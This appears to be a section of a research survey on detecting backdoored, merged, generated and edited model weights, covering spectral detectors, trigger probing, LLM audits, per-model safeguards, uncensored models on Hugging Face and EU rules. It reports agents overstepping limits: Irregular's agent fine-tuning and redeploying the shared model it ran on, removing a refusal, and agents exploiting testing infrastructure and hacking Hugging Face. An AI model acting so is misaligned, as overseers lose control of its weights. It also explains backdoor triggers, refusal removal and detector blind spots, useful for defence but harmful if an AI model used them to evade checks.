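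$$\Delta W = \sum_{k=1}^{r} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

An input in the direction $v_k$ comes out in the direction $u_k$, multiplied by the singular value $\sigma_k$. An adapter's spectral signature is a short list of statistics that describe these values. Two useful ones are the share of the total that belongs to the largest value, and the entropy $H$, which is high when the values are evenly spread:

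$$E = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_k \sigma_k}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

For two rank-4 adapters whose singular values both add up to 10, these come out as follows.

| Singular values | $E$ | $H$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |

A backdoor is often a simple rule, such as giving a fixed reply whenever a trigger appears. It might therefore depend mostly on one strong direction, as in the second row, while an ordinary skill uses many. Singular values are the same for every pair of factors $B$ and $A$ with the same product, unlike the entries of the factors themselves. They also take little computation, because an $r \times r$ matrix has the same nonzero singular values as the full change.

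Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a detector on this idea. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they computed five statistics: $E$, $H$, the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, and kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. They used logistic regression to combine the 20 numbers into a score. For each of three language models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, they fitted the detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters and tested it on 50 of each. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

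However, the backdoored adapters in the test used the same two triggers and range of poisoning rates as those in the fitting set. Only the random seeds were new. The detector can evidently recognise new examples of two known attacks, but the trial did not include a third attack or another training method. The detector raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 5.8%, slightly higher than in the example above.

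The most informative statistic also varied by model: kurtosis for Llama, $E$ for Qwen and entropy for Gemma. Each model family therefore needs its own labelled collection of good and bad adapters. The separation between good and bad adapters depended on the layer too. On a combined measure of separation from 0 to 1, layer 21 scored 0.79 and layer 9 scored 0.07.

In *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) asked whether such statistics can show what an adapter was trained to do. He made 38 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Ten came from ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Fourteen came from preference training with the preferences reversed, so that eight learned to favour harmful answers and six to favour unhelpful ones. He made ten without training, by calculating a direction from the model's internal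 activity and writing it into the adapter with a formula. The other four were left over from a pilot.

He reports results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. When the detector was fitted and tested on the same kinds of adapter, the AUC was 1.00 in every comparison. Adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of HEx-PHI's harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between score and compliance was 0.72.

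However, the sample was tiny, and the healthy adapters were trained with a different method than the harmful ones. A detector could therefore score perfectly by telling the two methods apart, without measuring harm. The comparison between harmful and unhelpful preferences avoids this problem because only the data differed, but its test set had only five adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random scores would separate the two kinds perfectly one time in ten.

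Calibration can be fragile even with a simpler statistic. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) measured how much the size of an adapter's changes varies from one weight matrix to another. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, this statistic perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones. On a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, the AUC fell to 0.65 because the random seed affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The threshold set for rank-16 adapters caught none of the backdoored adapters at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, so each rank needed its own threshold.

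### Adapters that no one trained

Most of these trials used adapters made by gradient descent, and a weight generator's outputs may look quite different. The closest published test of hand-edited weights is Paul's, which used adapters written by formula. A detector fitted on the preference-trained adapters had an AUC of 0.00 on this set, which means that every formula-written adapter scored as healthier than every preference-trained bad one. Yet the formula-written adapters had damaged the model so badly that it could only repeat tokens. A detector fitted on such adapters did separate them from healthy ones, so the weights contained a usable signal, but the first detector scored it in the wrong direction.

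Other detectors might make the opposite mistake and flag a legitimate repair. Astra's repair of the looping Qwen model changes each edited matrix along a single direction, so it has only one nonzero singular value per layer, with $E = 1$ and $H = 0$. A detector that treats concentration as a sign of a backdoor would probably flag this repair. It might give a better score to the version in which Mendoza-Smith added a second behaviour, since that version probably uses more directions.

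Merging could also cause false alarms. Take two harmless adapters, each with singular values of 3 and 3. Suppose they agree in the first direction and have opposite signs in the second:

$$\tfrac12\big(3u_1v_1^\top + 3u_2v_2^\top\big) + \tfrac12\big(3u_1v_1^\top - 3u_2v_2^\top\big) = 3u_1v_1^\top$$

Each has $E = 0.5$, and their average has $E = 1$. Real adapters rarely match this neatly, but a merge generally has a different spectrum from its parts, so a threshold set on the parts does not apply to the merge.

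Hypernetworks add their own patterns to the weights they generate. Code2LoRA uses the same matrices in all 28 layers, so a statistic that measures variation between layers would show none for any repository. Doc-to-LoRA makes higher-rank adapters for longer documents, so a single threshold could sort documents by length.

There seems to be no published trial of a spectral detector on hypernetwork-generated adapters or merged models. To run one, a developer would have to make bad outputs with the generator itself and fit the detector to those. The detector's errors could also be much more correlated than in the base-rate example, because outputs from one generator share so much structure that a badly calibrated detector might flag or pass nearly all of them.

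### Probing for hidden behaviour

Lelle's main experiment tested a detector that runs the model. The adapters turned a small Qwen model into a filter for prompt injections, which are texts meant to divert a language model from its instructions. The experiment assumes an attacker who controls the adapter's training and publishes the adapter. The backdoor makes the filter label an injection as benign when the text begins with a particular citation of an internet standard. On ordinary test prompts, the backdoored filters were about as accurate as clean ones.

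The detector puts each phrase $p$ from a fixed list in front of 60 known injections and records the share $r_p$ that the filter lets through. It then computes the average of these rates and the gap between the highest rate and the average:

$$\text{gap} = \max_p r_p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_p r_p$$

The gap between the highest rate and the average was about 0.02 for a clean filter. It was 0.70 for a filter with a fully working backdoor, which had a highest rate of 1.00 and an average of 0.30. A backdoor that responds to only one phrase raises the gap more than it raises the average, while one that responds to many phrases raises both.

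Lelle tried three lists on 30 backdoored and four clean adapters, with the thresholds set just high enough to flag none of the clean ones.

| Phrases in the list | Caught by the gap | Caught by the average |
|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 20, without the trigger but with similar citations | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| 15, with no similar citations | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |

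A real defender wouldn't know the trigger, so the second and third lists matter most. The similar citations worked because the backdoor also responded to other citations from the same series of standards. Even testing with the unrelated phrases detected every adapter whose backdoor worked most of the time, and the adapters it missed belonged to groups with average attack success rates of 31% to 56%.

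Unlike the weight statistic, the probing thresholds also worked without adjustment on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a small Llama model. Probing also takes little compute, since 21 phrases and 60 injections require only 1,260 one-word answers.

The evidence is weakest on the false-alarm rate. None of the four clean adapters triggered an alarm, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 53%, and Lelle chose the thresholds using those same four adapters. The threshold for the gap, 0.025, corresponds to the filter missing roughly two of the 60 injections after a single phrase. A clean filter slightly less accurate than these four could easily exceed it.

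The method also depends heavily on guessing the right kind of phrase. The gap failed completely with a second trigger that resembled nothing in the list. Because the method needs a task with known right answers, it would be harder to use on a chat model.

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner for backdoored language models that relies on poisoned models' tendency to memorise their poisoned training data. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a practical detector must make no assumptions about the trigger or the hidden behaviour. According to AI News, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It is designed for fixed triggers and does not repair the models it flags.

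Because the method relies on memorised data, it may not work on a model whose weights someone has edited directly. That model has never trained on poisoned examples and may have none to reveal. It is less clear whether the same problem applies to an adapter generated from a poisoned document, since some generators train their adapters to reproduce the document.

### Audits by a language model

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a language model can find a poisoned model just by reading its weights. They gave GPT-6 Astra pairs of models or adapters as plain text, told it that one in each pair was bad and asked which. Astra could read and write files but could not run code.

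The first pairs were language models with 190 million parameters, and one model in each pair produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. The attacker in this scenario can add text to the training data. The adapters were for the small Qwen model that Astra had repaired. Two of them made it always lie or always run a scam, and the harmless ones made it talk as if to a child or sound gloomy. The backdoored adapters made it add malicious links or refuse to help, but only when a keyword appeared.

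| Bad member of the pair | Correct answers | Chance of doing at least as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned after training | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Malicious adapter | 23 of 32 | 1% |
| Backdoored adapter | 30 of 64 | 73% |

The last row combines two settings for how long Astra reasoned, with 13 and 17 correct answers out of 32. Goworek and colleagues acknowledge that seven out of ten is not good evidence of skill either.

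Astra did best on the malicious adapters, where an audit is least needed because they misbehave all the time and a few ordinary questions would expose them. It did no better than chance on the backdoored adapters, which ordinary tests miss.

No audit identified a trigger. In the ten successful runs, Astra found a few rare tokens that had clearly been trained in the poisoned model but not in the clean one. It mistook them for the trigger, but they were probably left over from the gibberish, which drew on the whole vocabulary. Astra mostly concluded, also wrongly, that the model poisoned after training had learned to stop writing early. A reviewer who relied on these explanations would have looked for the wrong problem.

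The task was also easier than screening, because Astra always had two candidates and knew that exactly one was bad. An operator screening a million adapters wouldn't know how many were bad, or have a clean version of each one for comparison. Cost is another obstacle. The smaller model Qwen3.8-27B was right in 23 of the 28 audits it completed on the easiest pair, but it sometimes reached the limit of 300 turns, after reading about 10 million tokens. That could easily cost more than running a full safety test on the adapter.

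Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) concerns attackers who can change a model's weights and need to alter fewer than ten neurons. It reports that agents built on frontier models can identify the anomalous edits. In the underlying research, *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues used detectors that AI agents had built. Without the original model for comparison, these detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the unedited ones.

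This is a considerable achievement for such small edits, but the false-alarm rate is nearly twice that in the base-rate example. Among a million models of which 0.1% are bad, these detectors would flag about 97,800, including 914 bad ones. They would suit a company that examines a handful of models carefully much better than a service that generates thousands every hour.

TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* notes that a simple comparison with the original model reveals even tiny alterations. This is enough for someone who downloads a model and expects an exact copy. But someone who asked for an edit expects differences, and a list of them does not show whether the edit also added a second behaviour. Comparison has the same limitation for an adapter generated by a hypernetwork, because every value in it is new.

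A scanner that detects backdoors well may still be unable to clear a model for use. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on the 22 models used to develop it. The scanner labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored, and labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models as "suspicious". An operator who rejected only the models labelled as backdoored would therefore accept one backdoored model, while rejecting the suspicious ones as well would rule out all 22.

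### A safeguard generated for each model

*HyperSafe* gives each fine-tuned model a custom filter rather than judging whether the model is safe. The filter, called a safe side network, is a small neural network that runs beside the model and decides whether to answer or refuse each request. Training a filter for every new model would take too long, so a hypernetwork generates the filter's weights.

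The process begins with 50 ordinary prompts from the task that the model was fine-tuned for. The model reads them, and the system records its internal values $h_l(x_i)$ at each layer $l$ after the last token of each prompt. The averages form the model's activation fingerprint:

$$a_l = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} h_l(x_i)$$

Fine-tuning shifts these averages, so the fingerprint reflects how this model differs from others. The system separates each $a_l$ into its direction and the logarithm of its length. The hypernetwork combines these across layers into a summary of the whole model, then generates each layer of the side network from that summary and the matching layer's fingerprint. This takes less than a minute on one GPU and needs no harmful prompts or further training.

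The finished side network has 12 layers and adds 3% to 4% to the number of parameters. Each of its layers mixes information from the fine-tuned model with the output of the side layer before it:

$$h_k^{\text{in}} = \mu_k W h^{\text{model}} + (1-\mu_k)\, h_{k-1}^{\text{side}}$$

The hypernetwork also sets $\mu_k$, a number between 0 and 1 that controls the mix. After the last layer, the side network produces a score $\lambda$ from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Requests that score above 0.5 receive a refusal, and the unmodified fine-tuned model answers the rest.

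To train the hypernetwork, the researchers fine-tuned a base model on different datasets and trained a side network for each result in the ordinary way. The hypernetwork learned to reproduce those side networks from the fingerprints, and also to classify requests correctly. The researchers had 22 datasets. They held out four at a time and trained on the other 18, in three rounds, which gave 12 held-out models for each of two base models. The averages for those 12 were:

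| Measure | Base model | Fine-tuned | With side network |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B, harmful answers on BeaverTails | 4.0% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.0% | 22.2% | 0.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, task accuracy | 47.7% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful answers on BeaverTails | 3.6% | 19.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, harmful answers on HEx-PHI | 4.7% | 30.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2-7B, task accuracy | 53.4% | 73.0% | 72.8% |

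The training data for the side networks came from a separate part of BeaverTails, a collection of harmful prompts. HEx-PHI was not used in training, so it is the fairer test. Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter with 12 billion parameters, missed 6.7% of the HEx-PHI prompts. The side networks also worked when reused on fully fine-tuned versions of four LLaMA models, although the researchers had generated them for versions made with adapters.

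LLaMA lost more accuracy on two tasks than it did on average, falling 3.5 points on sorting news articles and 3.4 points on a set of general instructions. This design also risks refusing too many ordinary requests. When the researchers removed the part of the training that taught the hypernetwork to let safe prompts through, harmful answers fell to 0.0%, but average accuracy on four tasks dropped from 61.6% to 48.9%.

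The safeguard is itself a weight generator, so the questions about other weight generators apply to it too. It takes a fine-tuned model's fingerprint as its condition and can produce a different side network for every model someone might fine-tune. Even if the 12 held-out models were a random sample of everything people make from a given base model, 12 successes would show only that fewer than about 22% of the safeguards fail. The hypernetwork's training data also affects every safeguard it produces. Leaving out instruction-following datasets raised the rate of harmful answers on four held-out LLaMA models from 0.05% to 4.88%.

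All the models in the trial came from ordinary fine-tuning, with no merges, hand-edited models, outputs of another hypernetwork or backdoored models. The side network learned to recognise harmful requests, so it may be of little use when a backdoored coding assistant inserts a malicious link in reply to a harmless request. The fingerprint also comes from the model that the safeguard is supposed to control, and the trial did not test what side network the hypernetwork generates for a sabotaged model.

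## What is seen in practice, and what current rules require

Inspection methods help only if someone uses them before a changed model goes into service. For most public models, that person is either the uploader or the downloader. Much of this sharing happens on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of machine-learning models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found 1.86 million models there.

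### Adapters in circulation

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters, according to *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The most detailed recent count, in *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026), found 8,530 adapter repositories for seven widely used base models on 24 November 2026. Over the previous 30 days, the top 1% of these adapters received 30% of the downloads, and the top 10% received 51%. In an older snapshot of 156,438 repositories, the top 10% received 94.2%, but that snapshot covered other base models and a different period.

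Actual requests can be even more concentrated. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes a company whose services sent 250,138 requests to five adapters in eight hours. Kliukovkin, citing the same work, reports that the busiest five of more than a thousand adapters deployed for one model in one region received over 70% of requests.

People do combine adapters, though not often. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) covers 24 days of Alibaba's commercial image generator in late 2024. Of 68,195 processing records, 22.3% loaded at least one adapter and 1.6% loaded two to six. The service had 874 adapters, which allow 381,501 pairs, but only 1,090 records used a combination. The operator could therefore have tested every combination that customers used, but only after a customer had first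 requested it.

Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use an adapter, because an automated system may fetch the same file every day, while a company may download it once and serve a million customers. In Kliukovkin's census, ten authors contributed 32% of the adapters, and some entries are duplicates or successive versions from one training run. Merges are harder to count, and there seems to be no reliable total. The closest figure, from *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), is that 7% of downloads went to models at least two steps removed from the original, by merging or any other method.

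For weight generators, the biggest gap is that hub counts include only what people upload. A service that makes an adapter for each customer's document may never publish them, so it could produce more adapters in a day than Kliukovkin found, and the count would not change.

### Models with their refusals removed

Some people change a model specifically to make it stop refusing requests. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and found 3,471 original models with safety behaviour deliberately removed, 8,164 compressed copies and 547 merges. People published about 89 originals a month before the release of Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

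Other counts use different definitions and give different totals. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) reports 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. Hugging Face had flagged 16.5% of these models as not suitable for all audiences. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that by November 2026 more than 9,000 models had "abliterated" in their names, a common term for models with their refusal direction removed.

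These figures show that such models are easy to find, but they don't measure how many public models are unsafe. The searches depend largely on names and descriptions, so they find models whose makers advertise what they did. They would miss a chat model that lost some of its refusals when someone fine-tuned it on medical questions. An "uncensored" label also doesn't guarantee that a model will answer everything. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. The 10a Labs counts also rest on a single pass by a language model, and nobody checked its classifications against human judgement.

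There is less evidence about use. The same researchers found 1,643 applications on GitHub that integrate or recommend an uncensored model. The classifier labelled 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as tools for committing fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. Published code doesn't show whether anyone ran it, and the count excludes private deployments.

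### What the model pages document

Each model on Hugging Face has a page, called a model card, where its maker can describe the training and any tests. No one seems to have published a count of how many cards for adapters, merges or edited models report a safety test. Researchers could make one from the public 1.86-million-model dataset, which includes the full text of every card.

Researchers have checked more basic properties, and the results are not encouraging. In Kliukovkin's census, 1,246 of the 8,530 repositories had no configuration file in the usual place, so a user couldn't look up the adapter's rank there. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs* started from the base model with the most public adapters and filtered out those without licence information, those in an unsuitable file format and a few with broken weights, which left 958.

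An adapter's stated base model can be wrong. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly sampled public adapters matched its declared base model and whether it changed the weights by more than a trivial amount. Only six passed both checks. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% did not match their declared base model.

The published accounts of weight generators and edited models, including Text-to-LoRA's, concentrate on whether the change worked. No main section of Fan and colleagues' paper on self-editing models is about refusals. A commercial example is Hirundo's edited version of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, published in October 2026. In *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries. We Fixed It*, Luria (2026) reports that the original model wrote less secure code when the prompt named certain customers, such as a US defence contractor.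 The edit closed the three gaps Hirundo had measured, and the model still built working applications as often as before on ten other coding tasks. These are sensible tests of the edit's purpose and one kind of side effect, but the headline results include no test of harmful requests.

*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) discusses risk more openly, perhaps because removing refusals was the point of the study. According to its ethics statement, versions with refusals removed already existed for nine of the ten base models. For the tenth, the researchers put their versions behind a request form that approves everyone automatically. The form may discourage casual downloads or leave a record, but it won't stop anyone who wants the files. The researchers withheld their versions of Gemma-2-27B, one of the other nine models, because they could not tell whether Google's terms allowed sharing.

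### An agent that replaced the model it ran on

In the cases so far, a person decided to change the weights. The security company Irregular tested whether an AI agent would do so without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a system in which one copy of an open-weight model powered a coding agent and another copy powered the application that the agent maintained. Both copies loaded from the same file.

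The application was supposed to translate plain-language requests into kelp, a database query language the researchers had made up. Since the model had never seen kelp, it scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment. The agent had access to the application's code, an evaluation tool, training software, the model's weights and the path for deploying a new model.

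The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version with the new one. This fixed the application but also changed the model that would power future copies of the agent. In effect, the agent acted as a weight generator whose conditioning input was an ordinary bug report. The report didn't mention weights, so a filter that screens requests for signs of model training would not have blocked it.

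Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to training tools and weights, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the process from training to deployment.

The researchers also looked at what else such an update could do besides fix the queries. In one demonstration, the updated model memorized sensitive information during training and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. In another, the agent's update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, which an ordinary code fix would not normally do. For instance, if an agent trained the shared model on a company's support logs, details from those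 logs could surface in an unrelated application that never had permission to read them.

Irregular staged this environment. It chose a language that the model could not know, which made training an attractive fix, and gave one agent all the access it needed to carry out the training. Many companies keep training and deployment separate, or rent a model whose weights they can't change. The study shows that agents will sometimes choose training when they have the access to do it, but not how often they have that access in real companies.

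No documented incident outside a test seems to involve an agent replacing a model's weights on its own initiative. Agents have gone beyond their instructions in other ways. *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (Axios, 2026) describes an Australian man's assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation to move him up a waiting list. It also reports OpenAI's disclosure in August 2026 that its agents had exploited the company's testing infrastructure for weeks and then hacked Hugging Face. The hack makes unauthorised changes to stored models easier to imagine, but the article's account does not describe any. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no agent has replaced a model's weights, because a company would have to compare files to detect the change and might not notice it.

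### Who has to test a changed model under EU law

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, images or video. Providers must document these models, publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. Only providers of models with "systemic risk" must run safety evaluations, including adversarial tests. The law presumes this risk for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and the Commission can designate others.

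Someone who changes another company's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's test is whether the change used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach this threshold. The draft guidelines set a much lower threshold of about $3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, whatever the size of the original, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. For a model that only just counts as general-purpose, the threshold is now $3.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, eleven times as high.

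Weight generators fall far below even a low threshold, as the following example shows. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that training the guidelines' eight small reference models, which have up to 3.8 billion parameters, took between $7.5 \times 10^{22}$ and $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. If training a model with 8 billion parameters took only the lowest of these amounts, the threshold would be a third of that, or $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

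Merging two task vectors into this model takes about six operations per weight: two subtractions, two multiplications and two additions. A generator that makes an adapter by reading a document with the base model needs about two operations per weight for each token, so a 4,096-token document takes

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 4096 \approx 6.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The settings Lelle used are a realistic guide to ordinary adapter training: 200 steps, with 16 examples per step and at most 2,048 tokens per example. That is at most 6.6 million tokens, and training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token.

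| Change to the model | Computing used | Changes needed to add up to one third |
|---|---|---|
| Merging two task vectors | $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP | 520 billion |
| Generating an adapter from a document | $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP | 380 million |
| Training an adapter | $3.1 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP | 79,000 |

Arguably, the compute used to train the generator should count too. SHINE's hypernetwork was trained on 6 billion tokens of general text with a base model of this size. Even if each token passed through the model twice, and each pass used as much compute as a full training pass, the training would take about $6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, some 40 times below the threshold.

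The amount of computing used to modify a model has little to do with how much the change affects safety. Removing a model's refusals can take a few multiplications per weight. The compute threshold makes more sense as a way to decide who has to do paperwork. The Commission defends it on those grounds, since a low threshold would turn thousands of hobbyists into regulated providers. Even a modifier who exceeds the current threshold generally has to document only the modification and any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission.

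The rules are stricter for a company's changes to its own model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), later development by the original provider, including fine-tuning, always belongs to the same model's life cycle, and the one-third rule does not apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), providers must also continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks. A developer with a systemic-risk model therefore can't avoid this duty by calling a merge or an edit minor. But a third party who merges the same model and uploads the result usually has no duty under these rules to test it. The repository host isn't the provider either, since the guidelines assign that role to whoever develops and uploads the model.

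A company that builds the merged model into a product may still have other duties as the provider of an AI system. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models, although providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. There is no sign of a change to the one-third rule.

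### When laboratories test their own models again

The leading laboratories also have voluntary safety frameworks, whose 2024 and 2025 versions set several kinds of trigger for new evaluations. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better methods as well as more computing) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework relied more on capability. Its triggers included updates with unexpectedly large gains, as well as changes such as releasing the weights or allowing fine-tuning if these made earlier safety reports out of date.

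None of these versions made every change to the weights a trigger. The laboratories revise the documents often, so the current rules may differ. A trigger based on compute or capability can miss merges and edits that make a model less safe without making it more capable, as happened when Gemma was merged a tenth of the way back to its base model.

It is also becoming less clear what counts as one model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Fable 5 would have some safeguards that users can't see. These safeguards make the model less effective at certain work by altering prompts, changing its internal state or using parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which includes adapters. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. If an adapter is attached only for some requests, testing the standard weights doesn't cover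 the model that handles those requests. Willison objects to the secrecy, which also makes it harder for outsiders to test the altered version.

### Measures available now

The simplest measure is to sign the weights. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice it changes if even one weight does. A digital signature ties the fingerprint to a publisher, so users can tell whether a file is the one the publisher released. Checking the signature would reveal a replaced model like the one in Irregular's experiment, unless the agent also held the signing key. But a signature establishes only where a file came from, so a backdoored adapter can have a valid one. Lelle points out that users can check a well-known base model by its hash but can't verify what data an adapter was trained on. There seems to be no study of how often hub users check signatures, or whether doing so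 prevents harm.

Records of origin cover the base model, the components of a merge, the generator's version and the condition it was given. The best evidence for them comes from Aharon and colleagues' audit, although it concerns quality, not safety. They merged four public adapters into a Llama model. Accuracy on school mathematics fell by 21.7 points when the set included an adapter made for an earlier version of Llama, and by 9.2 points when that adapter was excluded. Checking two version names thus prevented more than half of the loss. Aharon and colleagues say that an adapter can pass both of their checks and still contain a backdoor or weaken refusals.

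Approval before deployment means that a changed model can't go into service until someone other than its maker has tested it. Irregular recommends separate controls on whether a task's scope includes changing the model and whether the finished model may replace the old one. The experiment supports restricting access, since agents with training tools and weights were more likely to propose fine-tuning. It doesn't measure how well an approval step works, and no other published trial appears to either.

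An approver also has to test the finished weights, because harmless training examples can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, and a review of the data would miss this. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that defences designed for one stage, such as before or during fine-tuning, rarely worked against attacks from another. An operator who screens documents at upload therefore has good reason to also test the resulting adapters.

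Offering only a fixed set of tested models removes the problem of unseen outputs, and the usage figures suggest this would often be practical. An operator needs 459 prompts per adapter with no harmful output, or 2,295 in total, to show that each of five adapters has a harm rate below 1%, with the 5% error allowance split equally among them. Five adapters would have covered over 70% of requests in the region with more than a thousand adapters. Covering half of the downloads in Kliukovkin's census would take about 705 adapters and 670,000 prompts, which is still feasible for a large company.

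If the operator still serves untested adapters for the other 30% of requests, anyone looking for an unsafe adapter can choose from those, so the menu works as a safety measure only if the operator refuses those requests. Whether the software enforces this depends on its settings. According to Kliukovkin's survey of serving software, KServe loads only adapters that the operator listed at the start, while vLLM can add new ones as it runs. None of the 62 research systems in the survey has protection against malicious adapters as a design goal.

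Rollback, or returning to an earlier version, is easy while an adapter is a separate file, because vLLM and several similar programs can unload it. Otherwise the operator needs a saved copy of the original. In a system like Irregular's, that copy has to be somewhere the agent can't overwrite. No published trials seem to have tested how quickly operators notice a bad model and restore the old one. Restoring the old model also can't take back information the bad one has already revealed.

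Rollback hardly works once weights are published. 10a Labs found that other people repackaged each original uncensored model an average of 2.4 times, often under separate accounts and on other sites. One account with 936 such copies has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but the researchers report that its models still circulate.
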